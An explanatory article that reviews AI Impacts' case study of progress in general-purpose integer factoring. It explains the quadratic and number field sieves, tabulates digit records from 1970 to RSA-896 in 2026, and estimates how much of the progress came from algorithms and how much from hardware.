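# AI Impacts' case study of progress in integer factoring

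## What did AI Impacts want to learn from factoring, and how are large numbers factored?

To factor a whole number is to write it as a product of smaller whole numbers, as in 15 = 3 × 5. Nobody has published an efficient way to factor numbers of several hundred digits on an ordinary computer, but mathematicians have spent decades increasing the size of the numbers that can be factored. *Progress in general purpose factoring* is a short web page that tracks this increase on classical (non-quantum) computers from 1970 onward. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on how artificial intelligence may develop, published the page on 16 March 2017 and last updated it on 7 October 2017. The group adapted most of it, "with substantial revision", from the factoring section of Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey of how algorithms had improved in several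 fields.

AI Impacts could not work out how much of the progress in factoring came from better algorithms. The computing used for record factorings grew about ten-thousand-fold over the period, and the group writes that it is unsure how much of the overall progress this explains. Grace had already called the hardware share "unclear" in 2013. The abstract of her report gives a figure for its fields taken together, with gains from algorithms roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, but she had no such measurement for factoring.

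AI Impacts chose factoring because it is an algorithmic problem with a good written record, and because the people working on it seem to have been trying to improve what the record measures, the length of the numbers factored. The group hoped the case would inform expectations about algorithmic problems in general, including AI. It wanted to know whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps, how much warning precedes a period of fast progress, and whether measured performance improves when researchers hail a conceptual insight. It also wanted to know how software and hardware interact. For instance, a much better algorithm might draw more machines to the problem, so that results improve by more than the algorithm alone would explain.

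Algorithmic progress here means better performance from the same computing hardware, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Grace's report, defined it in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*. It includes new methods, better settings for old methods, and faster code. Hardware progress means more computation for the same money. A factoring record depends on both, and on the size of the budget, since, as AI Impacts points out, someone with enough machines could always have gone past the current record.

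To separate the algorithms' contribution from the rest of this mixture, one would want to know how much extra work each additional digit takes. Grace found it hard to settle on a reasonable expectation, and AI Impacts left the exercise for "further research". The theory of the algorithms is the place to look for an answer.

### Why people factor large numbers

Much of the interest in factoring comes from cryptography. In RSA encryption, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described in 1977, the public key contains a large number that anyone can use to encode a message. Decoding is quick only for someone who knows the number's prime factors, as Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* explains. The number is normally a semiprime, the product of two primes, both of them large in this case. A computer can easily multiply the primes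 but may be unable to recover them from the product. Anyone who relies on RSA therefore needs to know how large a semiprime other people can factor.

On 18 March 1991 RSA Data Security, a company that sold products built on RSA encryption, opened a public factoring contest. Kaliski (1991), in *RSA factoring challenge*, wrote that one purpose was to "track" the state of the art. According to Kaliski (2005), a later encyclopedia entry also titled *RSA factoring challenge*, the list began with 41 semiprimes, ranging from 100 to 500 decimal digits in steps of ten. Every quarter the biggest prize went to whoever had factored the smallest number still open, to keep attention on the boundary between feasible and infeasible. Entrants could also report their method and their computing time in MIPS-years (one MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a machine running a million instructions per second).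 Reporting these was optional, so the contest's records may not show how much effort each result took.

In 2001 RSA Laboratories, the company's research arm, added numbers with fixed prizes of up to $200,000, and in 2007 it ended the contest. By then it had published 54 semiprimes, now known as the RSA numbers. The early names give a number's length in decimal digits and most of the later ones give it in bits, so RSA-768, which has 232 decimal digits, is smaller than RSA-260, as Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*. An older puzzle, RSA-129, appeared in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in 1977 with a $100 reward. Rivest estimated that it would take 40 quadrillion years to solve, but volunteers working over the internet solved it in 1994.

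RSA numbers are hard to factor because they lack the properties that special-purpose methods use. Trial division quickly finds a very small factor, the elliptic curve method finds a moderately small one, and a special version of the number field sieve works on numbers close to a high power. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at a French computer science laboratory, includes 2^1061 − 1, a 320-digit number that the volunteer project NFS@home factored in August 2012, when the record for numbers without a helpful form was 232 digits. The running time of a general-purpose factoring algorithm depends only on the size of the number. AI Impacts restricted its records to these algorithms because a longer number with a helpful form can be easier to factor than a shorter one without it.

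### Two squares that differ by a multiple

Trial division tests 2, 3, 5 and so on as divisors of N. It takes about √N steps when N is the product of two primes of similar length. For a 30-digit N that is around 10^15 steps, and every two additional digits multiply the number of steps by ten.

The record-setting methods start instead from the difference of two squares. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest in which he had five minutes to factor 8051. He failed to notice that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. This is Fermat's method, and it is fast only when the two factors are close together. It can be improved by accepting two squares whose difference is any multiple of N, the number being factored. Seelhoff first used that idea in 1886, according to *Historical Background of the Number Field Sieve Factoring Method*,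 and Maurice Kraitchik revived it in the 1920s.

Pomerance, in *Smooth Numbers and the Quadratic Sieve*, shows how it works on 1649. Start with the first whole number whose square exceeds 1649, and subtract:

- 41² − 1649 = 32
- 42² − 1649 = 115
- 43² − 1649 = 200

None of these remainders is a square, but the product of the first and third is, since 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80². Apart from multiples of 1649, 41² is the same as 32 and 43² is the same as 200, so (41 × 43)² is the same as 80². The product 41 × 43 is 1763, which leaves a remainder of 114 when divided by 1649. So 114² and 80² must differ by a multiple of 1649, and their difference is 6596, or 4 × 1649.

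That difference is also (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. Each prime factor of 1649 must therefore divide 34 or 194. Euclid's algorithm, a very fast way to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, gives 17 for 34 and 1649. Dividing 1649 by 17 gives 97, so the complete factorization is 1649 = 17 × 97.

The last step sometimes fails. With N = 2041, for example, one can arrive at 601² and 1440², but 601 + 1440 = 2041, and the greatest common divisor is 1, which doesn't help factor N. At least half of all possible solutions work, so a few more attempts are normally enough.

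For a large N, nobody could try every combination of remainders to find those whose product is a square, as it is for 32 and 200. In the 1970s, John Brillhart and Michael Morrison made the search routine by writing each remainder as a product of primes: 32 = 2⁵, 115 = 5 × 23, 200 = 2³ × 5². A product is a square exactly when every prime in it occurs an even number of times. Both 32 and 200 contain an odd number of 2s, but their product is 2⁸ × 5², which is a square. The 115 is little use because its 23 would have to be matched by a 23 in another remainder, and multiples of large primes are rare.

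So one keeps only the smooth remainders, which have no prime factor above some chosen bound B. Once there are more of them than primes up to B, some subset must multiply to a square, and one can find it with linear algebra. Each remainder becomes a row of 0s and 1s that records whether each prime occurs an even or odd number of times, and the task is to find rows whose sum is even in every column.

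The slow part was testing each remainder for smoothness. In 1981 Pomerance realised that a sieve could do this, much as the sieve of Eratosthenes finds primes by crossing out multiples. The prime 7 divides x² − 1649 exactly when x is 2 or 5 more than a multiple of 7, so at x = 44, 47, 51, 54 and so on. A computer can jump straight to those positions and divide out the 7. After it has done this for all primes up to B and their powers, the remainders reduced to 1 are the smooth ones.

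This is the quadratic sieve, the leading general-purpose method of the 1980s and early 1990s. Pomerance credits the reduced computation, along with other convenient features, with doubling the length of the numbers people could factor. The quadratic sieve is still used for shorter numbers. On 14 July 2026 Christoph Heinrichs and Fabian Januszewski used Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* (2026), a version that runs entirely on graphics processors, to factor the 155-digit RSA-155. Another team had first factored that number in 1999 with the method's successor.

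### The number field sieve

In the quadratic sieve the remainders have more than half as many digits as N, and long numbers are much less likely to be smooth than short ones. In 1988 John Pollard circulated a letter describing a way to work with far smaller numbers. His method at first applied only to an N close to a high power, but by 1990 Joe Buhler, Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance had extended it to general numbers. The result, the number field sieve, is the fastest publicly known classical method for large general numbers, and record-setters have used it since 1996. *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) breaks it into five steps.

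The first is polynomial selection. One needs two polynomials that both give a multiple of N at the same whole number m. In the simplest recipe one chooses a degree, say 3, rounds the cube root of N down to get m, and writes N in base m. For 1649 this gives m = 11, and 1649 = 11³ + 2 × 11² + 6 × 11 + 10. So the polynomial x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10 equals 1649 at x = 11, and the second polynomial is simply x − 11, which is 0 there. For a real record the choice matters a great deal, because some pairs of polynomials produce smooth values much more often than others. Boudot and colleagues spent about 76 core-years on this search when they factored RSA-240, out of roughly 1,000 in total. (A core-year is one processor core running for one year.)

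The next step, sieving for relations, takes the most computation. For each pair of small whole numbers a and b, the two polynomials yield two integers. In the toy case these are a − 11b and a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³. If both are smooth, the pair is a relation. With a bound of 5, the pair a = −1, b = 1 is a relation because it gives −12 and 5. The pair a = 1, b = 1 gives −10 and 19, so it is not a relation, because 19 is a prime greater than 5. Different machines can search different regions, so a team can spread this step over as many computers as it can get.

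A record-size computation collects billions of relations, too many to handle comfortably, so a filtering step does some of the linear algebra in advance to shrink the matrix while keeping most of its entries zero.

The linear algebra proper, the second most computationally demanding step, finds a set of relations in which every prime occurs an even number of times on both sides. One side belongs to a number system larger than the ordinary integers (a number field, hence the name), where a product can pass this even-exponent test without being a square. The quadratic sieve avoids this problem. Leonard Adleman addressed it by adding a few yes-or-no tests to each row, which makes a false square very unlikely.

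The square root step then recovers the two numbers whose squares differ by a multiple of N. From there the procedure is the same as with 114 and 80, and the computation required is negligible compared with the sieving.

### The cost formulas and what they leave out

Both sieves spend most of their time searching for smooth numbers, so the same estimate applies to both. Suppose the numbers to test have a typical size X, and set the bound B at X^(1/u), so that X has about u times as many digits as B. The chance that a number of size X is smooth is then roughly 1 in u^u. Each sieve needs about B smooth numbers, so the total work is about B × u^u. Raising B makes smooth numbers more common but also increases how many are needed. With the best choice of B, the total work is about exp(√(2 · ln X · ln ln X)), where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(y) means e to the power y. This estimate treats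 the remainders as if they were random numbers. That assumption is unproven, but Pomerance reports that it has roughly held in practice.

In the quadratic sieve X is a little above √N, so ln X is about half of ln N, and the estimate becomes

exp(√(ln N · ln ln N)).

Since ln N is proportional to the number of digits, the exponent grows roughly as the square root of the number's length. In the number field sieve the length of X grows only as about the 2/3 power of the length of N. The same reasoning then gives

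exp((64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The number field sieve's exponent grows roughly as the cube root of the number's length, multiplied by a constant of about 1.923. For small numbers, that constant outweighs the benefit of slower growth. Taken at face value, the formulas imply that the quadratic sieve is about three times as fast at 100 digits, that the two methods are equally fast near 125 digits, and that the number field sieve is about 270 times as fast at 250 digits.

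Pomerance placed the practical crossover somewhere between 100 and 130 digits, which looks like excellent agreement, though some of that is probably luck. The full version of each formula multiplies the exponent by 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The theory does not give its value for any particular N, and even a small value matters because it is in the exponent. If it were 0.05 for a 250-digit number, the number field sieve would need more than fifteen times as much computation as the bare formula predicts. Boudot and colleagues warn of "a significant lack of accuracy" for this reason. For RSA-130, a 130-digit number factored in 1996, the bare formulas put the number field sieve's time at about 77 percent of the quadratic sieve's, but Pomerance cites an estimate of about 15 percent for the actual computation.

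Much of the practical progress also came from changes to the omitted term. Programmers made the quadratic sieve considerably faster over the years, mainly by switching between many polynomials, and Pomerance notes that these variations changed only the o(1). Conversely, Don Coppersmith's variant of the number field sieve lowers the constant from 1.923 to 1.902, which made it the best method on paper in 1996, although people had long thought it completely impractical. The formulas are more reliable for comparing two nearby sizes under the same method, where the unknown term is likely to change little and mostly cancels, than for judging how much a method has improved.

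## How fast have the records grown, and how smoothly?

AI Impacts measured progress by digit records, where a record is the first time anyone factors a number with at least a given number of digits using a general-purpose algorithm. There is no official register of these records, so AI Impacts compiled them from several sources, some much better than others.

For records from 1990 onward, AI Impacts relied mainly on Scott Contini's FactorWorld list, which gives the size, date, algorithm and computing time for each record. Twelve of the numbers on the list set digit records. Nine were RSA numbers, and three came from the Cunningham Project, which collects factorizations of numbers one more or one less than a power, such as 11^281 + 1. The form of these numbers can make them easier to factor, but once someone has divided out the smaller factors, a general-purpose algorithm may be the fastest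 way to split what remains. AI Impacts also used a table of the 54 RSA numbers, 19 of which people had factored by 2017.

The evidence from before 1990 is thinner. A 1988 paper by Arjen Lenstra and others describes the state of the art as of that summer. One group was factoring 90-digit numbers in about six weeks with the idle time of 24 workstations, another had factored a 92-digit number in 95 hours on a supercomputer, and Red Alford and Carl Pomerance had needed about four months and 100 IBM PCs to factor a 95-digit number. Lenstra's group had reached 106 digits, and AI Impacts infers that it raised the record from 95, though it found no explicit claim of this.

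The figures for 1970 and 1980 come only from Pomerance's recollections in his 1996 essay. He wrote that "hard" 20-digit numbers were barely possible to factor in 1970 and that factoring 50-digit numbers was becoming commonplace in 1980. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 20 digits was the limit in 1970 while 50 digits was close to routine in 1980, so the 1980 limit was presumably higher. AI Impacts labels these early points as approximate, and it's probably best to treat the series as starting in 1988.

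The dates are accurate only to the year. For example, Contini and Pomerance put the 116-digit record in 1990, but Lenstra later dated it to January 1991. AI Impacts kept 1990. The difference hardly affects an average over decades, but it matters for gaps of a year or two.

A record also shows only that someone factored one particular number. Other numbers of the same length may still have been out of reach for most people. AI Impacts found at least eight numbers that seemed difficult but were not records, and many of them were factored five to seven years after the first number of their size. In 1996, factoring a 116-digit number from a "most wanted" list was still an achievement.

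The table below adds exact dates from LORIA where available, and the records set since AI Impacts last updated its page. It leaves out a 107-digit record from about 1989.

| Date | Digits | Number | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 20 | (recollection) | – |
| 1980 | about 50 | (recollection) | continued fraction method |
| 1988 | 106 | – | quadratic sieve |
| 1990 | 116 | Cunningham number | quadratic sieve |
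| June 1993 | 120 | RSA-120 | quadratic sieve |
| April 1994 | 129 | RSA-129 | quadratic sieve |
| April 1996 | 130 | RSA-130 | number field sieve |
| February 1999 | 140 | RSA-140 | number field sieve |
| August 1999 | 155 | RSA-155 | number field sieve |
| January 2002 | 158 | part of 2^953 + 1 | number field sieve |
| April 2003 | 160 | RSA-160 | number field sieve |
| 3 December 2003 | 174 | RSA-576 | number field sieve |
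| 2 May 2005 | 176 | part of 11^281 + 1 | number field sieve |
| 9 May 2005 | 200 | RSA-200 | number field sieve |
| 12 December 2009 | 232 | RSA-768 | number field sieve |
| 2 December 2019 | 240 | RSA-240 | number field sieve |
| 28 February 2020 | 250 | RSA-250 | number field sieve |
| 3 September 2026 | 260 | RSA-260 | number field sieve |
| 19 September 2026 | 270 | RSA-896 | number field sieve |

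### How many digits a year?

AI Impacts' headline figure is growth of about 4.5 digits a year in the largest number factored since 1970. The figure is the increase, 232 − 20 = 212 digits, divided by the 47 years from 1970 to 2017, when the group published the page. But the latest record at that point was set in 2009. Measured to 2009, the growth was 212 digits in 39 years, or about 5.4 digits a year.

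Grace's 2013 report gives a higher figure, 5.5 digits a year, for basically the same data, largely because it uses a different end date. (The text of her report also misprints 232 digits as 222.) Counting up to the present is reasonable if one wants to include the years without a new record after 2009, but the average then falls every year until somebody sets another record.

AI Impacts puts growth at roughly 6 digits a year for the period with good data. This matches the rise from 106 digits in 1988 to 232 in 2009, which is 126 digits in 21 years. Starting from the 95-digit record just before the one set by Lenstra's group would raise the rate to 6.5 digits a year.

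### Was progress smooth between 1988 and 2009?

AI Impacts describes progress over these two decades as "relatively smooth". It counts thirteen more records after the 106-digit one, an average of one every 1.6 years. About half came in the same calendar year as the previous record or the year after, and the longest gap was four years. These figures are correct, as Contini's twelve records plus the 107-digit one make thirteen, and seven of the thirteen gaps are a year or less.

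The largest single step was the last, the 32 digits between RSA-200 and RSA-768. From 1988 to RSA-200, the record had grown by an average of about 5.5 digits a year, so AI Impacts counts the step as over five years of progress (it comes to nearly six). But the two records were four years and seven months apart, so RSA-768 arrived only a little over a year ahead of the earlier trend.

The size of the step also depended on which number the team chose to attempt. Thorsten Kleinjung and twelve colleagues skipped five other unfactored RSA numbers of 210 to 232 digits to work on RSA-768. They spent half a year choosing polynomials and almost two years sieving on many hundreds of machines. If anyone had factored RSA-210 and RSA-220 first, the same progress would have appeared in the data as several ordinary steps.

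RSA-200 is a better candidate for a real jump. The 24 digits it added also amount to more than five years of progress at the earlier rate, and they came one week after the previous record. But that record was only two digits longer than RSA-576, from December 2003, so it's probably fairer to say the record grew by 26 digits in 17 months. That is still about three times the average pace for the period.

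There is a bigger problem with calling the period smooth, which is that the pace changed a lot within it. Extending the comparison to 2026 gives:

- **mid-1988 to January 2002:** 52 digits, or about 4 a year
- **January 2002 to December 2009:** 74 digits, or about 9 a year
- **December 2009 to February 2020:** 18 digits, or about 1.8 a year
- **February 2020 to September 2026:** 20 digits, or about 3 a year

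Dividing the data at January 2002 exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the record had barely moved in the previous two years. Dividing at August 1999 instead gives about 4.4 digits a year before and 7.5 after, which is still a large difference.

"Relatively smooth" is a fair description in the sense that no single record was worth more than about six years of earlier progress. But the average rate would have predicted the next decade poorly. At 6 digits a year from 2009, the record would have reached 292 digits by the end of 2019, but it reached only 240.

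### The slow decade, and RSA-240 and RSA-250

AI Impacts noted in 2017 that seven years had passed without a new record. The gap was eventually ten days short of ten years, more than twice as long as any gap between 1988 and 2009.

On 2 December 2019, Fabrice Boudot, Pierrick Gaudry, Aurore Guillevic, Nadia Heninger, Emmanuel Thomé and Paul Zimmermann factored RSA-240 using CADO-NFS, an open-source implementation of the number field sieve. With the same software and hardware, they also set a record for the discrete logarithm problem, on which other cryptographic systems depend. The problem is to recover an unknown exponent from the result of a calculation modulo a prime. *RSA-240 Factored* (2019), on Bruce Schneier's security blog, reproduces their announcement, which gives a total of roughly 4,000 core-years for the two records. Factoring RSA-240 took about a quarter of that time.

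Less than three months later, on 28 February 2020, the same six people factored RSA-250. The computation took about 2,700 core-years, with 2,450 for sieving and 250 for linear algebra, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). The team used tens of thousands of machines and finished in a few months.

After that nobody set a record for six and a half years.

### RSA-260

Early on 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X, followed by "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm this with a single division. Cook wrote about the announcement the same day, and by the next day an online catalogue of notable primes had an entry for the other factor, *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026).

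It was much less clear how he had done it. Lu wrote that he had used only "good old paper and pencil", presumably as a joke. Another Cognition engineer mentioned at least seven months of testing primes "by hand". An early Scientific American article, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, reported that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but that Devin, Cognition's AI software engineer, had produced conflicting reports. Neither Lu nor the company had answered the magazine's questions. The article's guess was that Lu had picked primes at random and divided RSA-260 by each until one worked.

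That guess can't be right. There are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits, so a computer that tested a trillion of them every second would take about 10^108 years to test them all.

Lu explained the factorization on 9 September, in a post on Cognition's website. He had used the number field sieve, in a version of CADO-NFS that he adapted for graphics processors (GPUs) and ran with Devin's help. So AI agents did take part, and Lu's account should replace the early report, whose author had no details from him. Later coverage follows Lu's account. For instance, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, credits GPUs and AI agents in its headline. The agents helped with the software and with running the job, but the method was the one record-setters had been using for thirty years.

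Lu estimated that the factorization took about 4,900 GPU-days, or 13.5 GPU-years, and would have cost about $400,000 at market prices. That is about $3.40 per GPU-hour. Cognition did not pay this, because the job ran on spare capacity that Lu said the company could not have used for anything else. He put the marginal cost at zero, which is slightly too low because a busy GPU uses more electricity than an idle one.

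This is hard to compare with RSA-250, because a GPU-year and a core-year are very different amounts of computation. Thomé, whose team set the two previous records, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to need roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. On the processors his team used, that would be around 8,000 core-years. He called the result "certainly feasible" but "not exactly low-hanging fruit".

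### RSA-896, sixteen days later

RSA-260 held the record for just over two weeks. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) announced that he had factored RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits, "with Claude" on 19 September, and gave both of its 135-digit factors. Stephen Weis is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis too used idle GPUs.

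*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is a little over twice Lu's figure for RSA-260. According to a Japanese summary of Weis's post, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Claude helped adapt CADO-NFS to run on GPUs and then managed the computation as a low-priority job, which used up to 2,048 GPUs whenever Anthropic's regular work left them free. Running all 2,048 for the full ten days would have taken 56 GPU-years, so the job must have used a little over half of them on average. Weis did not think he had made the number field sieve itself meaningfully faster.

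These two records change the recent growth rate considerably. On 2 September 2026 the average since RSA-768 was about 1.1 digits a year, counting up to that day. It was 1.7 the next day, after RSA-260, and 2.3 by 19 September. All of these are far below the 6 digits a year of 1988 to 2009. (By coincidence, AI Impacts' crude figure for the whole period has survived. From 20 digits in 1970 to 270 in 2026 is still about 4.5 a year.)

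Whether the two records of September 2026 count as a jump depends on the baseline. AI Impacts compared each step with the average rate since 1988, which had fallen to about 4 digits a year by 2026. By that standard, the two records together equaled five years of progress, about the same as the largest steps before 2009. Compared with the pace between 2009 and 2020, they equaled about eleven years. But they followed a gap of more than six years, so much of the increase could be catching up by people who happened to have a lot of idle GPUs.

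In November Lu also factored RSA-270, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that monitors the security of RSA keys. RSA-270 has the same number of digits as RSA-896 and is one bit shorter, so this did not set a digit record. It came only eight weeks after the first factorization of a 270-digit number, whereas AI Impacts had often found a lag of five to seven years. As of 1 December 2026 the site still listed RSA-896 as the largest RSA number factored.

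### What a list of records can miss

People can also make progress that never appears in such a list. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. Nobody has publicly factored an RSA number of that size, which is about 309 digits, so the digit records do not yet reflect this progress.

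The public records may also leave out secret results. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to some of their findings about cryptography, which may not concern factoring. A week earlier, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, had said that leading AI companies might hold undisclosed results that could affect current security standards. But he rejected rumours that one of them had a practical polynomial-time factoring method (one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number's length), according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

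## How much of the progress came from better algorithms?

The computing used for record factorings rose about 10,000-fold between 1990 and 2010. AI Impacts estimates that the computing a dollar could buy grew about tenfold every four years over the same period, or about 100,000-fold in total. From this comparison, it concludes that the records show "something like digits that can be factored at a fixed expense". Taken literally, the two figures mean that the cost of a record fell tenfold, but neither is accurate enough to support that.

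Even with a fixed budget, the comparison includes hardware progress, because the same amount of money buys more computation every year. Algorithms may also have improved, and separating the two effects requires an estimate of how much extra work each additional digit takes, which AI Impacts did not make.

The 10,000-fold figure also has a problem with units. It comes from a graph Grace made from the computing times on Scott Contini's list, which are in MIPS-years before 2000 and in GHz-years afterwards (a GHz-year is one year on a processor whose clock ticks a billion times a second). Grace counted one GHz-year as 1,000 MIPS-years, which amounts to one instruction per tick. She chose this rate because it was simple and roughly right, but she noticed that the graph seemed to dip around 2000, which suggests that a GHz-year is worth somewhat more than that. Specialists have mostly stopped making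 such conversions. In *CSE291-14*, a set of lecture slides on the number field sieve, Thomé (2022) advises stating how much processor time the whole computation would have taken on one named type of processor.

### A rough estimate for 1999 to 2009

RSA-155 and RSA-768 are good numbers to compare because teams factored them about ten years apart, both times using the number field sieve. The estimate below is new and rough.

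The formula for the required computation implies that RSA-768 should need about 6,100 times as much as RSA-155. The usual figure for RSA-155 is about 8,000 MIPS-years. RSA-768 took the equivalent of almost 2,000 years on a single 2.2 GHz processor, or about 4,400 GHz-years, which is 4.4 million MIPS-years at Grace's rate. That is only 550 times as much as RSA-155, which suggests that the algorithms had become about 11 times as efficient.

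At AI Impacts' rate, hardware performance per dollar improved 316-fold over ten years. The last column of the table compares the two gains by their logarithms, so a tenfold gain counts half as much as a hundredfold one.

| MIPS-years in a GHz-year | Growth in computing used | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic gain as a share of hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550-fold | 11-fold | 42% |
| 2,000 | 1,100-fold | 5.6-fold | 30% |
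| 3,000 | 1,650-fold | 3.7-fold | 23% |

Algorithms contributed perhaps 20 to 40 percent as much as hardware, less than the 50 to 100 percent that Grace reported for the fields she studied, taken together. Larger budgets also contributed a little. In the first row, the 6,100-fold increase is the product of 316 from cheaper hardware, 1.7 from extra spending and 11 from algorithms. In the last row, spending contributed a factor of about 5 and algorithms a little under 4.

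It's hard to say which row is right. The RSA-768 team estimated that its computation took on the order of 2^67 instructions, or 4.7 million MIPS-years, which seems to support the first row. But that figure is also about one instruction per clock tick, so the team may simply have counted ticks. The figure for RSA-155 may also cover only sieving. If so, it should be compared with the 1,500 years of sieving for RSA-768, which raises the gain in the first row to about 15-fold.

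### How much does the formula's missing term matter?

The estimate depends heavily on the cost formula, which leaves out the unknown o(1) term in the exponent. If that term were 0.05 for both numbers, RSA-768 would be about 9,500 times harder than RSA-155, and the algorithmic gain would be 17-fold instead of 11-fold. A term that changed with the size of the number would matter much more. If, for the same version of the algorithm, it were 0.02 lower for RSA-768 than for RSA-155, the gain would drop to about 4-fold, and if it were 0.045 lower, there would be no gain.

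RSA-240 and RSA-250 allow a direct test of the formula, since the same team factored both with the same software and reported the computing time for the same processor. The formula predicts that RSA-250 would take 2.7 times as long as RSA-240. The published total of 2,700 core-years for RSA-250 leaves out polynomial selection, which Thomé puts at 150 core-years. With that included, RSA-250 took 2,850 core-years and RSA-240 took 953, a ratio of 3.0.

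That is close for a step of ten digits, but an error of 10 percent every ten digits would compound to a factor of about two between RSA-155 and RSA-768. An error of that size in this direction would double the estimated algorithmic gain. Part of the excess may come from the software. The team had already set the bound for sieving primes at about 2^31 for RSA-240, the highest CADO-NFS allowed, so they could not raise it for RSA-250.

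Over a longer range, the formula may also err in the opposite direction. A table in Thomé's slides gives rounded computing times of 1 core-year for a 512-bit number such as RSA-155, 1,000 for RSA-768 and 900 for RSA-240. If the first figure is the 1999 effort converted to a modern processor, the algorithmic gain was about 6-fold by 2009, in line with the estimate above. But if it is the time a 512-bit number takes with recent software, RSA-240 is only about 900 times harder than RSA-155, while the formula predicts nearly 14,000 times. Most or all of the apparent gain since 1999 could then be an error in the formula. The table doesn't show which reading is correct, so "perhaps 4-fold to 11-fold" deserves fairly low confidence.

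### A comparison on identical processors

Better evidence exists for a shorter period. To judge how much of their own achievement came from hardware, Boudot and colleagues used discrete logarithms, which a version of the number field sieve can also compute. They declined to compare RSA-240 with RSA-768, which was factored ten years earlier, because the result would have "very limited meaning". Another team had set the previous discrete logarithm record in 2016, for a 768-bit prime, and had spent about 4,000 core-years collecting relations for it.

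Boudot and colleagues ran their own program on exactly the same type of processor and found that they could have collected the relations for their 240-digit record in about 3,100 core-years. The 240-digit problem is 2.25 times harder according to the cost formula. They would therefore have done 2.25 times as much work in 78 percent of the time, a nearly threefold gain on the same hardware.

This comparison avoids the trouble with units, and the formula only has to account for a gap of eight digits. But it is a single comparison, for one stage of a related problem, and some of the difference may come from how the two teams wrote their programs. The new team doesn't seem to have saved time on relation collection by leaving more work for later stages. Its linear algebra took 625 core-years, while the earlier team used about 1,300 for everything other than relation collection, though on different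 processors.

None of the gain required a new algorithm. The sieve divides its search into many small regions. Every candidate in a region is divisible by a chosen number, called a special-q, which leaves less to factor. Boudot and colleagues used products of two small primes as their special-q's, so the relations contained fewer large primes and produced a smaller matrix. Thorsten Kleinjung had proposed this for factoring in 2006, but the team knew of no practical computation that had used it.

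They also put a lot of effort into choosing parameters. They sieved a small sample, generated fake relations that resembled the real ones, and ran the later steps on those to estimate how large the matrix would be. For the discrete logarithm, this predicted the matrix size to within 10 percent, months before the real data was complete.

The RSA-240 factorization also used another old idea, batch smoothness detection. The program sieves for only one of the two values that must be smooth, then tests the other value for all the surviving candidates together by finding the factors they share with a huge product of primes. Daniel Bernstein had published the underlying technique by the early 2000s. The 2016 discrete logarithm team had already used it, so it can't explain the threefold gain. RSA-240 was the first record factorization of a general number to use it.

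A threefold gain in about three years is fast compared with the estimate for 1999 to 2009. But projecting that pace forward would be a mistake, because the team drew on ideas that had accumulated for more than a decade.

### A new algorithm is worth more on larger numbers

The estimates so far cover improvements to the number field sieve but leave out the benefit of switching to it from the quadratic sieve. That benefit grows with the size of the number being factored. Going from 155 to 232 digits multiplies the estimated computation by about 190,000 for the quadratic sieve and about 6,100 for the number field sieve. By the formulas alone, the number field sieve is about 4 times as fast as the quadratic sieve at 155 digits and about 120 times as fast at 232.

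With the computation that the number field sieve needs to factor RSA-155, the quadratic sieve could factor a number of about 147 digits. With the computation needed for the 232-digit RSA-768, it could factor one of about 200 digits. Switching from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve was therefore worth around 8 digits in 1999 and 32 digits in 2009, even without any further improvement to the algorithm. The exact figures are unreliable because the formulas compare different methods poorly, but the advantage clearly grows with the size of the number being factored.

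How much of the progress came from algorithms therefore depends on the baseline. The algorithmic gain by 2009 was about 11-fold over the number field sieve of 1999. Over the quadratic sieve it was about 350-fold (190,000 divided by 550), which slightly exceeds the hardware gain. Most of the 350-fold gain came from applying an existing method to numbers large enough to benefit from it, and people could attempt those numbers only because they had more computation. Hardware and algorithms multiplied each other's value, so there is no unique way to divide the credit.

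### An old method on new hardware

Grace suggested estimating the contribution of algorithms by subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress, in fields where she could separate the two. Running an old method on new machines is a fairly direct way to measure the hardware contribution. Paderborn University's factorization of RSA-155 in July 2026 comes close to such a test because it used the quadratic sieve. That method last held the digit record in 1994, with the 129-digit RSA-129.

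The job took about 700 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At about $3.40 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Eric Lu's estimate for RSA-260, that would cost about $2,400. The integer appears to be the largest anyone has factored with the quadratic sieve.

The same program factors the 100-digit RSA-100 in 51 seconds on one H100, so RSA-155 took about 49,000 times as long. The formula predicts 33,000. An error of about 50 percent over 55 digits is reasonable for a formula with an unknown term in its exponent.

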